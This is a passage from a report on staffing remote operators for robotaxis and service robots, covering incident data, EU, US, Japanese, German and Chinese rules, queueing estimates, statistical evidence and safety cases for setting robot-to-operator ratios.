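The Austin incident shows that a car can follow a dangerous answer from a remote agent, and the San Francisco incident shows that about 70 agents were not enough that day. Neither incident shows how often such failures occur, because that calculation requires both the number of failures and the number of times one could have happened.

The number of school bus violations is uncertain. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reported 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin mainly because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. NHTSA's own total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*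 (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a violation that no camera or witness records does not lead to a citation.

How often Waymo's cars meet a stopped school bus is even less clear. Its safety chief said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that they have "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Assuming 2,000 a week for 20 school weeks, the 32 recorded violations would be one in every 1,250 encounters. But the encounters cover the whole country, including cities where nobody was recording violations, and may include moving buses, so the rate per stopped bus could be many times higher.

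Because of this uncertainty, people have drawn opposite conclusions. Waymo is confident that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, while Koopman's rough calculation suggests that the cars commit perhaps ten times as many violations as human drivers. In the January incident, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles, but a single incident is also too little evidence to show who is right.

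Wrong answers from agents are harder to count than violations, because a bus camera records a car driving past but not the message telling it to go. The agent's part in the January case became public because federal investigators examined it. Other recorded violations may or may not involve a wrong answer. As an invented example, if agents answered 20,000 requests a day and one answer in 100,000 was dangerously wrong, they would give 73 dangerous answers a year. The public might hear of only one, because it was caught on camera and investigated.

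Mass stops are easier to notice, since 100 stationary cars attract attention. But the stops in San Francisco and Wuhan are only two events, about three months apart. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about an eighth of the observed rate to more than three times it. The two stops also had different causes and involved different companies, so even an accurate average would be of little help in predicting how often another fleet will stop.

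The lack of investigated cases is weak evidence that service robots are safe. A delivery robot that blocks a wheelchair user for a minute causes no crash and may not send a help request, so neither the police nor the company's log would record it.

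## What laws, permits and standards require

Most laws on service robots do not limit how many one operator may supervise. Some give the operator duties that become hard to fulfil for a large fleet, and others leave staffing to the company. The clearest numerical limits apply to drones and driverless taxis.

| Rule | Machines per operator | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | No limit | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
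| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No limit | No longer applies directly to AI in machinery; equivalent rules due by August 2028 |
| Japan's Road Traffic Act | No limit | Pavement robot rules in force since April 2023 |
| Florida's delivery robot law | No limit | In force since 2017 |
| Germany's autonomous driving law | No limit | In force since July 2021 |
| California's driverless vehicle rules | No limit in the 2018 version | Rewritten in April 2026 |
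| US drone rules (Part 107) | One, without a waiver | In force |
| Proposed US rules for long-distance drones (Part 108) | Case by case | Final rule under review |
| China's driverless taxi guidelines | Three | Issued in December 2023 |

### Machines sold in the European Union

From January 2027, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will apply to new robots sold in the EU. It has a category for "autonomous mobile machinery", which can carry out its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. A self-driving floor scrubber or a hospital delivery robot would fit this description.

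Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", defined as "remote non permanent surveillance". This resembles on-request support, because the supervisor does not have to watch all the time. The supervisor must, however, receive an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation needs attention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see where it is moving, directly or through cameras.

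These limits could cause difficulty in the earlier example of the fallen scooter, where the operator draws a path for the delivery robot to get past and finish its errand. That goes beyond restarting the robot or moving it to safety. The manufacturer might instead classify drawing the path as remote control. The operator would then count as a "driver", and the robot would have to stop automatically if, for example, it received no valid signal within a set time.

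A machine must not operate when its supervisory function is inactive. It is unclear whether an active function requires a person at the desk or only a working connection. If a connection is enough, one supervisor could be responsible for 1,000 robots. This rule also sets no limit on how long an alert may wait for an answer. In the heavy rain example, all the robots in the queue could have sent the required alerts and still waited 11 minutes.

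The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise operators' fatigue and stress, partly by "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Watching eight robots through a night shift seems to require such concentration. But the regulation defines "operator" as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, and defines "supervisor" separately, so a company could argue that the ergonomic rule does not cover staff who only watch.

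These duties fall on the manufacturer, which may have no say in how many people a customer puts on the night shift. However, the manufacturer must consider foreseeable misuse by customers, and an understaffed control centre is easy to foresee. It could test the robots with different numbers of supervisors and state the maximum number of robots per supervisor in the instructions.

### Human oversight after the AI Act changed

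The EU AI Act was also going to apply to robots whose AI performs a safety function, such as detecting people. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

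Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it sets no general staffing ratio. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, two competent people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule would apply to a security robot that identified people this way. It resembles the idea of having a second agent check before a robotaxi passes a possible school bus.

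On 27 July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus (text on EUR-Lex) moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where the full high-risk requirements apply. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028 (provision reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, warns in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the practical effect will depend on how the Commission writes these requirements.

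The Commission's instructions cover the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, as well as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They do not list Article 26, which requires a company using a high-risk system to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. The new machinery rules could therefore require robots to be designed so that people can oversee them, without requiring the companies that use them to employ enough people to do so.

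The AI Act still applies directly to uses that it lists as high-risk in their own right, including remote biometric identification. The security robot would therefore still need the two-person check when these requirements take effect on 2 December 2027.

### Pavement robots in Japan and the United States

Japan's Road Traffic Act has a category for delivery robots on pavements, called remotely operated small vehicles. They may be up to 120 cm long and 70 cm wide and travel at up to 6 km/h. They must follow the rules for pedestrians and give way to people on foot. The company operating them must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, at least a week before starting.

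The person operating the robot must handle the controls reliably and move it at a speed and in a manner that does not endanger others. The Act sets no fixed ratio of robots to operators, but someone responsible for ten robots owes this duty for each of them, even when two need help at once.

Before the new category took effect, companies needed a road-use permit from the police, who could attach conditions to each trial. Panasonic announced in 2022 that it had permission to run robots in a planned town in Fujisawa, south-west of Tokyo, without staff walking beside them. One operator in a control centre watched four robots. The permit process let the police judge that ratio for one company's robots on known streets. A notification system makes expansion easier but gives the authorities less chance to examine each increase in robots per operator.

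The United States has no equivalent national law for pavement robots, but more than a dozen states have their own. Florida's law defines the operator of a delivery robot as the company, or a person acting for it, that directly controls the robot or monitors its navigation and operation. The law does not specify how closely an operator has to monitor. In SAE International's vocabulary, someone who waits for a telephone to ring is not monitoring it, so an operator who helps only on request might not meet Florida's definition. If a court decided that receiving alerts counts as monitoring, each operator could supervise many more robots.

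Cities can be far stricter. San Francisco's 2017 ordinance allowed companies only to test delivery robots, with no more than three per company and nine in the whole city. A person had to stay within 30 feet of each robot. A company that already pays someone to walk with each robot has little reason to build a remote control centre. However, that person is close enough to move a robot off a kerb ramp, which an operator on another continent might not do in time.

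### Road rules in Germany and California

German law requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off its automated driving and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but when the vehicle signals that it needs a decision, the supervisor must assess the proposed manoeuvre and approve it if appropriate. If the vehicle has put itself in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must promptly contact any passengers.

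These duties indirectly limit each supervisor's workload. If vehicles regularly waited ten minutes because their supervisor was busy with others, the company would find it hard to argue that it was meeting its duties. But "promptly" is vague, and an inspector would need the request log to see how long vehicles had waited.

Germany's implementing regulation of 2022 requires supervisors to have a suitable technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or certification as a technician. Waymo's agents need a driving licence and the company's own training. A technical qualification may help when a vehicle has a technical fault, but it is less obviously useful for recognising a school bus. The German requirement also makes supervisors more expensive, which gives companies a stronger reason to assign more vehicles to each one.

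California's 2018 rules for testing cars without anyone at the wheel required remote operators to hold the correct driving licence and complete training. The company had to monitor each vehicle's status and communication link continuously. Software could do much of this, so the rules did not require a person to watch every video feed. They also set no ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

California approved a rewrite of its autonomous vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026, which a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant update since driverless testing began in 2018. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and operating weather when public safety requires it. If a company's operators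 could not keep up with its fleet, the DMV could reduce the number of vehicles instead of telling the company whom to employ.

Under the rewrite, companies have also had to provide a dedicated emergency line since 1 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records, and must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the San Francisco power cut, one dispatcher's call to Waymo lasted 53 minutes. A separate state law, AB 1777, gives companies two minutes after an official's warning to direct their vehicles to leave or avoid an emergency area. Software could send that instruction to hundreds of cars at once, so companies might meet the deadline without more operators.

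Neither the German nor the Californian rules apply to an ordinary delivery robot on a pavement. Senator Markey has called for federal action on the remote staff of driverless vehicles, but that would not cover most service robots either.

### One person and many drones

In the United States, under the Part 107 rules for small drones, a person needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to pilot more than one drone at a time. This limit made sense when the pilot had to keep the drone in sight and steer it. Without a waiver, a delivery company whose drones fly themselves beyond the pilot's view would need a separate pilot for each drone in the air.

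Part 108 would replace individual waivers for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) with a general system. The US Department of Transportation describes the proposal as "performance-based", meaning that a company must achieve a safety result but has some choice over how. FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* describes two new jobs at companies with an operating certificate. The operations supervisor is responsible for safety and security across the company, and the flight coordinator oversees flights.

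In aviation law, "operator" means the company, not the person at the screen. Under the proposal, the company becomes responsible for training, and CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that the company's staff would not need a traditional pilot's certificate. AirData, which sells drone-management software, says one flight coordinator could oversee several aircraft. SkyTrade, another drone business, claims that some flights might not need a coordinator, because the requirement would depend on the manufacturer's instructions.

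The FAA would let a delivery company with no more than 100 active drones apply for a simple permit, while a larger one would need a certificate. Before granting a certificate, the FAA would conduct a thorough review and require a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks. The limit is based on the number of active drones regardless of staffing, so a company with 100 drones could apply for a permit even if it had only one coordinator.

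Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would consider, case by case, plans to fly several drones at once. The FAA could then allow more drones at once if they can handle their own emergencies, but a small company would find it hard to predict what the FAA will accept.

The flight coordinator would give high-level commands, such as sending a drone home, but would not steer. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that companies and industry groups objected because this removes a skilled pilot as a last resort and could halt services that rely on one. Their concern is understandable, since a drone whose software cannot find a safe landing place cannot park and wait for help as a ground robot can. But a person who takes manual control of one drone has little attention left for the others, so a company that counts on manual rescue would need enough pilots to handle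 several failures at once.

The FAA published its proposed Part 108 rule on 7 August 2025 and had 16 months to issue the final version. The rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Ryan also mentions a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, on gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Until the FAA issues a final rule, companies cannot rely on the proposed staffing arrangements.

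### What standards add

Technical standards are usually voluntary unless a law, customer or insurer requires them. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch objects or help people walk. Manufacturers that follow it must identify hazards and reduce them through design, for instance by limiting speed and force or stopping the robot safely after a fault. ISO has since been revising the standard to cover service robots more widely.

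UL 3300, an American and Canadian standard for service robots used in homes and businesses, deals largely with dangers from the machine, including fire, electric shock and collisions. It does not set a maximum number of robots per operator. A certificate can therefore be good evidence that a robot will stop before it hits someone, but it does not show whether anyone will respond when the robot needs help.

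The AVSC best practice on remote assistance, which covers triggers and minimal risk conditions, is more relevant to a control centre. Companies can use it to organise operator training and procedures, but it too does not specify a staffing ratio. TÜV SÜD therefore had no standard ratio to compare with Waymo's when it audited Waymo against the best practice.

The AVSC document covers driverless road vehicles. A hospital could borrow its approach but would have to write its own rules for a robot carrying blood samples or one blocking a patient's door.

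### Should the law set a number?

The 2023 guidelines from China's transport ministry require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully automated taxis. This fixed ratio is easy to understand, and inspectors can check it by comparing the staff on duty with the vehicles in service. They don't need data on how often the vehicles request help, which all seven companies withheld from Senator Markey.

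A strict ratio also provides spare capacity. With one operator for every three robots, the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots would need 34 operators instead of five. They would be busy only 10% of the time on a normal day, but they could easily handle three times as many requests in heavy rain. If all 100 robots needed help at once, the last would wait about four minutes, compared with half an hour with six operators.

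Operators would cost $3.40 per delivery instead of 50 cents, assuming the earlier example's wage of $20 an hour and two deliveries per robot per hour. Starship put its saving over a human courier at $3 to $4, so the rule could remove most of that saving. The company would also have less reason to improve its software, because halving the number of requests would not let it employ fewer people.

Even paying for more operators per robot would not help robots that lose their link to the control centre, as the taxis in Wuhan may have done, or that send no request for help while nobody is watching.

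A fixed ratio also affects large and small companies differently. The next table compares a legal ratio of 20 robots per operator with a rule that the average wait must stay below 30 seconds. It reuses the queueing example, with one request per robot per hour and an average handling time of two minutes.

| Working robots | Operators at 20 robots each | Average wait at that ratio | Operators needed for an average wait below 30 seconds |
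|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4 minutes | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 24 seconds | 5 |
| 400 | 20 | 1 second | 16 |

Under the ratio, the small company could comply and still leave its robots waiting for minutes, while the large company would have to employ four more people than it needs to meet the 30-second limit. The waits would be shorter if stopped robots sent no further requests, but the pattern would be the same. A waiting limit is stricter than the ratio for the small company, which is a disadvantage for a new business but better for the person whose path its robot is blocking.

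A limit on the average wait is also too weak on its own, because a company could meet it despite one very bad hour. A regulator could instead require companies to answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds in every hour, with a shorter limit for robots in a road. It would also need to limit wrong answers. Otherwise, a company could meet its target by telling operators to approve plans without checking them properly.

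The main weakness of a performance rule is that the company usually holds the evidence. It decides when to start timing a response and which messages count as help requests. A robot that never asks for help cannot exceed a response-time limit, even if it has blocked a pavement all morning. Regulators would need their own definitions and access to raw logs, which they could compare with complaints or with stops that other people record. A small city may not have anyone who can do this.

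A permit can combine a limit on robots per operator with a performance requirement. A city might start with four working robots per operator on duty and raise the limit when the company shows that waits and mistakes stay low. The city would have to specify whether backup staff count and whether one person may cover robots in another city during the same shift, because otherwise a company could count the same operator under two permits.

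This seems better suited to service robots than a single national ratio, because a shelf-stocking robot can wait in places where a pavement robot cannot. The permit should also lapse or need review after a major software update, because the requests that robots still send may take operators longer to handle.

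## What evidence would justify a staffing ratio

A city that lets a company raise its staffing ratio when waits and mistakes stay low has to decide how low they must be and for how long. Waits are easy to measure because the log records every answered request. Harm is much rarer and usually takes several failures in a row, so a company can go months without any even while its operators are supervising too many robots.

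### From hazard to harm

*Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) traces such sequences for a model fleet of 100 to 300 driverless taxis. The vehicle is the first line of defence and the remote operator is the second, so a collision becomes a risk when both fail to deal with a problem. The study identifies 43 hazards and 912 "failure modes", the ways the vehicle, the operators or the maintenance staff could contribute to a hazard. It ranks the hazards on descriptive scales and does not estimate failure rates, so a company can use it to decide what to measure but not to predict the results.

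Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, lists what must happen for remote assistance to work. The vehicle must recognise a situation it cannot handle, reduce the danger and get its call through. A skilled operator must then be free, understand the scene and have the authority to act. The next table gives invented rates for the ways this can fail in a fleet of 300 delivery robots.

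| Step | Invented rate | Cases a day | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazardous situation arises | 3.3 per robot per day | 1,000 | A count from recordings or traffic data, whether or not the robot asked for help |
| The robot does not ask | 1 in 100 situations | 10 | Staff review of random recordings, and hazards planted on the route |
| Help comes too late | 1 in 100 requests | 9.9 | Time from request to usable answer, against a deadline for that kind of request |
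| The answer is wrong | 1 in 1,000 timely answers | 1 | A second person's judgement of a random sample, without seeing the first answer |
| The robot's own checks miss the problem | 1 in 100 of the 21 failures above | 0.2 | Replays of missing, late and wrong answers in simulation or on a test course |

As a formula, with each term after the first expressed as a share:

uncaught cases = situations × [not asked + asked × (late + on time × wrong)] × missed by the robot's checks

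The result is about one uncaught case every five days. Not all of these would hurt someone, but nothing except luck would prevent it.

The formula assumes that the robot's checks work equally well after every kind of failure, which is probably too optimistic. If a robot does not ask for help because its cameras missed a child, the same cameras will not trigger its brakes. Suppose the checks miss one in five cases in which the robot did not ask for help, but only one in 100 of the others. The fleet would then have about two uncaught cases a day, ten times as many as if the checks missed one in 100 of all cases. Ma and colleagues point out that an operator also relies on data from the vehicle, so the operator may miss a fault that the vehicle's self-diagnosis misses.

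When operators help only on request, the staffing ratio mainly affects how many answers are late or wrong. In the table, operators who answered every request instantly and correctly would prevent only about half of the 21 daily failures, because the other half come from robots that never asked for help.

### Measuring hazards, delays and mistakes

Hazards should be counted whether or not the robots notice them. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) uses road-sensor data to reconstruct a day's traffic at 1,097 motorway merge points in three Californian counties, and counts every merge in which two vehicles could have met. This deliberately overcounts hazards, because most such merges end safely. A delivery company could similarly count the crossings during which a car could have reached its robot. However, the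 study's data came from one ordinary Wednesday in August 2018, and the hazards of an ice storm would need a separate count.

How long a delay is acceptable depends on how soon the robot needs help. Five minutes may be acceptable for a robot beside a wall, while ten seconds may be too long for one in the road. Response time should also be measured until the robot has an answer it can use. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, suggests that the often-quoted response time of ten seconds might be enough for an empty motorway, but that a driver asked to step into a chaotic scene might need 45 seconds or a minute. A company that stops timing when an operator opens the video would miss all of that time. These figures are Koopman's estimates, not measurements.

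To find remote assistants' wrong answers, reviewers have to check answers that caused no trouble as well as those that did. Koopman describes a San Francisco case in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap with a crossing vehicle that had the right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. If the junction had been empty, the same mistake might have gone unnoticed.

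### The requests that robots never send

Late and wrong answers leave a record, but when a robot fails to request help, the request log has no entry. Seven companies would not tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles receive help, and even that figure would not include the requests that were never sent.

Failures in which a robot does not ask for help may be among the most dangerous. Koopman argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the vehicle did not recognise that it should ask. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman in San Francisco, then dragged her underneath it during a manoeuvre meant to improve safety, which it began without waiting for remote help. Koopman also warns that counting requests can make safety worse if managers press for fewer of them. A company could assign more robots to each operator by making the robots slower to ask, which would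 shorten the queue but leave some failures out of the request log.

Watching random recordings is the most direct way to find unsent requests, but it is slow. If the 300 robots each work ten hours a day, the ten unsent requests in the table amount to one in every 300 robot-hours. To find 30 of them, a reviewer would have to watch about 9,000 hours of video at normal speed, which is more than four years of full-time work. Software could pick out long stops and sudden braking for review, but it may miss the same problems as the robot's own software.

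Comparing two separate sources can give a rough total of unsent requests, using the capture-recapture method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose reviewers find 50 unsent requests in a month, complaints from the public reveal 40, and ten cases appear in both. The reviewers found a quarter of the cases that people complained about, so their 50 are probably about a quarter of all cases. That puts the total at about 200, of which only 80 are known. The estimate will be too low if the cases that are easy to see on video are also the ones that annoy people, as seems likely.

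A company can also plant hazards. Jiang and colleagues built failures into their simulated tunnels at known points, so they could compare when the robot got into trouble with when people stepped in. A delivery company could put a cardboard barrier or a fake trench on a closed pavement and count how often its robots ask for help. This gives a clear failure rate, but only for the hazards the company thought to plant.

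### How long is long enough?

Once a company can recognise harmful answers, it can calculate how many harmless ones it needs. If a harmful answer occurs with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. After *n* answers without a harmful one, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

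If 300 robots each send ten requests a day, the operators give 3,000 answers a day.

| Claim about harmful answers | Answers needed without one | Days needed | What the claim still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 | Almost one every 33 days |
| Fewer than 1 in a million | 3,000,000 | 1,000 | Almost one every 333 days |

The number of days is correct only if the company would notice every harmful answer. If its reviewers check one answer in 50 and have no other way to find mistakes, they see only 60 a day. Showing that the rate of harmful answers is below one in 100,000 would then take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

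The trial can continue after one harmful answer, but supporting the same claim then takes about 474,000 answers, or 158 days in total. The company should decide on the length before starting, because extending the trial until the results look good gives it extra chances to pass by luck.

A small company with 20 robots would need 1,500 days to support the claim that a fleet of 300 could support in 100. The small company may be no less safe, but it cannot show this by counting incidents.

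*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) describes the same problem for driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot prove that the cars are safe enough, at least for deaths and injuries, and that developers need other evidence.

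### Why good days may not count

The rule of three treats every answer as a separate trial. But 1,000 requests during one power cut show only how the control centre responds to that power cut. If requests come in groups of ten that succeed or fail together, the 300,000 answers count as only 30,000 trials, and the company can claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000.

For an event that stops the whole fleet, the right unit of observation may be a day. If no such event occurs in 100 days, the upper limit on its rate is 3% a day, or about 11 a year. A company could pass its 100-day trial of harmful answers and still have almost no evidence about fleet-wide stops. A trial that runs from May to August also provides no evidence about icy conditions.

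Software updates also limit how much evidence a company can collect. If the company changes its software every 30 days, each version handles about 90,000 requests, enough to show a rate below one in 30,000. To combine results from several versions, the company has to argue that the changes could not have made things worse. It could support that argument by replaying old requests on the new software, but the replays would not include new kinds of failure. Koopman makes a similar point about Waymo's school bus violations. If they were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier miles were driven on different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around buses.

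Raising the ratio of robots to operators changes the operators' work, so some of the old evidence no longer applies. An error rate measured with 10 robots per operator may not hold with 20, because operators have less time between requests and may hurry. Evidence about how robots respond to wrong answers is easier to carry over, since a robot rejects a bad path the same way however busy the operator is. A company that wants a higher ratio therefore has to measure delays and mistakes again, but does not have to repeat everything.

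### Tests that averages cannot replace

Koopman argues that companies need a way to bring in more remote staff quickly, and that their vehicles must stay safe during a communications blackout. The four tests described here are inferred from those demands and from the failures in earlier sections, not taken from a standard.

A staged surge shows what happens when many robots request help at once. The next table uses the fleet of 300, with one request per robot per working hour and two minutes per request. The average waits come from the Erlang C formula.

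| Working robots per operator on duty | Operators on duty | Utilisation | Average wait on a normal day | Time to free the last robot if all stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 33% | Under 1 second | 20 minutes |
| 15 | 20 | 50% | Under 1 second | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 15 | 67% | 2 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 25 | 12 | 83% | 27 seconds | 50 minutes |

Going from 10 to 20 robots per operator leaves the average wait almost unchanged but doubles the figure in the table's last column, which a company looking only at the average would miss. That figure is the ratio multiplied by the handling time, whatever the size of the fleet, so pooling sites does not help when every site is in trouble. To test a ratio under these conditions, the company could replay requests from its worst day, two or three times as fast, to operators who do not know when the drill will start. The drill would also show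 whether handling times rise under pressure, which the table does not account for.

The drill should include the places where robots stop. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on how a driverless vehicle resumes its journey after a safe stop, mentions that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from one fleet. Similarly, six stopped robots may block a pavement that has room for one.

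The company can test the loss of a link by disconnecting robots on a closed course and recording where they stop and how soon somebody notices. It should sometimes disable the warning too, because Ma and colleagues include the case in which the vehicle's self-diagnosis does not detect the failed link. They also suggest that the company running a fleet could keep vehicles out of areas with poor reception. Losing a whole centre can overload the staff elsewhere, so a drill for that should measure how long the company takes to send in more operators or take robots out of service.

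Planted requests test whether operators give the right answer. A control centre could mix recorded scenes with known answers, such as a school bus whose flashing lights are hard to see, into the ordinary queue. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The control centre's software must stop answers to planted requests from reaching a real robot, and it should withdraw these requests if real ones are waiting. The busiest periods would then contain few planted requests, so they would need a separate drill.

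Hard scenes give results much sooner than easy ones. Suppose operators get 1% of the planted scenes wrong at the current ratio, and the company wants a good chance of detecting a rise to 2%. It needs about 2,300 answers at each ratio, which takes 39 days at 60 planted requests a day. With easy scenes that operators get wrong only 0.1% of the time, detecting a doubling takes more than a year at each ratio. Results from hard scenes show whether a higher ratio makes operators worse, but not how often operators are wrong in ordinary work.

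Operators should work full shifts at the proposed ratio, including nights, before it becomes permanent, because short laboratory sessions reveal little about fatigue. The company could compare the mistakes operators make on planted scenes in the first and last two hours of a shift. It should include some very quiet shifts with one serious problem near the end, because an operator who has had nothing to do for hours may miss it.

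### Raising the ratio in steps

Kalra and Paddock recommend rules for driverless cars that can change as the technology develops. A control centre could apply the same idea by increasing its staffing ratio in steps. A company with 300 robots might begin with ten working robots per operator on duty, then try 15 and 20, repeating the surge drill and the planted scenes at each step.

Before the first increase in robots per operator, the company and the city should write down what results would allow the next increase and what results would bring the ratio back down. For example, they could allow the next increase if operators answer 95% of requests within their deadlines and make no more mistakes on planted scenes than before. They should agree on this in advance because a company that has already let staff go has a strong reason to explain away a bad month.

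The second set of limits would be useless if the company waited for someone to get hurt, but it can use more frequent warning signs, such as wrong answers that the robots rejected. If the robots' checks stop 99 of every 100 wrong answers, they will reject about 99 for every dangerous answer that gets through. A rise from 99 rejections a month to 150 is very unlikely to be chance, whereas a rise from one dangerous answer to two could easily be. A fall in rejections is harder to interpret, because operators may be making fewer mistakes or the checks may be missing more of them.

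Some limits have to take effect within minutes. When utilisation passes 70%, the company could stop sending out more robots, as Zoox reduces the number of available cars when its operators are busy. It would also need trained spare staff, and should occasionally call them without warning and count how many are answering requests ten minutes later.

Someone must also have the power to stop the service. The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend driving while school buses were running, after problems between its vehicles and the buses, and Waymo refused. Koopman asks whether people outside the company should help make such decisions. He also suggests giving driverless vehicles a points system like the one for human drivers, so that repeated violations would force a company to stop driving or avoid certain conditions. A city could adapt this to staffing by lowering a company's permitted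 ratio after a set number of serious mistakes.

The last increase, from 20 robots per operator to 25, may not be worthwhile. It saves only three people on each shift, compared with ten for the increase from 10 to 15, and it raises utilisation to 83%.

### Putting the argument in a safety case

This evidence needs an argument connecting it to the ratio. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a control centre, the main claim might be that one operator on duty can safely support 20 working delivery robots on the pavements of a named town. The company would support that claim with a further claim about each kind of failure in the hazard table. It would also list its assumptions, such as robots sending no more than one request an hour, so that everyone knows when the argument no longer holds.

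The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL published in 2020. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) explains that it deals with the quality of the company's argument and is not a test. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it covers risk analysis, testing, metrics and how people interact with the machine, but sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria. A company could therefore follow UL 4600 to argue for 20 robots per operator, but a city would still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

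ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor need not come from outside the company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The company does not have to publish its safety case, and the assessment report states how far the case conforms to the standard without giving its contents. A city that receives only this report would know little about the waits or mistakes behind the ratio. Waymo's summary of its TÜV SÜD audit omitted similar details.

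The evidence for a staffing ratio would be better if a reviewer from outside the company could read the raw logs, choose the planted scenes and decide when to hold surge drills. This goes further than UL 4600. Without such a reviewer, operators might learn to recognise the company's own test scenes, and managers might schedule every drill for a time when the centre is well staffed.

Companies could share some of the work of identifying hazards. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a database of technical and human hazards for centres that monitor and steer ships from shore, so that each new pairing of ship and centre can reuse earlier analysis. The paper also reports that few studies of automated ships explicitly consider the centre. A similar database for service robots would help the company with 20 robots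 find its hazards, but the company would still have to measure how often its own operators make mistakes.

### Do slow, light robots need less proof?

The evidence described above suits robotaxis, but for collision risk it is largely excessive for a robot that moves at walking pace. A 50-kilogram delivery robot at 6 km/h has about 70 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h has roughly 2,000 times as much. But a slow robot can do harm without hitting anyone. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that the key question is whether a remote operator's decision can harm road users, not whether the operator has a steering wheel. The same question applies to robots away from the road.

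The evidence needed for a delivery robot depends on where the robot is. An operator who misjudges a bin beside a wall makes a meal late, but one who sends the robot across a road at the wrong moment may cause a driver to swerve. The company could accept weaker evidence for bins than for road crossings, but the stronger evidence takes far longer to collect. If one request in ten concerns a crossing, operators for the fleet of 300 give 300 such answers a day. Showing that fewer than one in a million is harmful would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. It would be more practical to ensure that no answer can send the robot into the road unless its own sensors also show that the way is clear, and then test that check thousands of times.

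A hospital robot moves indoors among trained staff, who can push it aside if it blocks a door. Its main danger may be delay, because a safe stop does not protect a patient who is waiting for a blood result. The hospital would need less evidence about collisions than a street fleet would, but more about late responses from operators, including during a lift failure.

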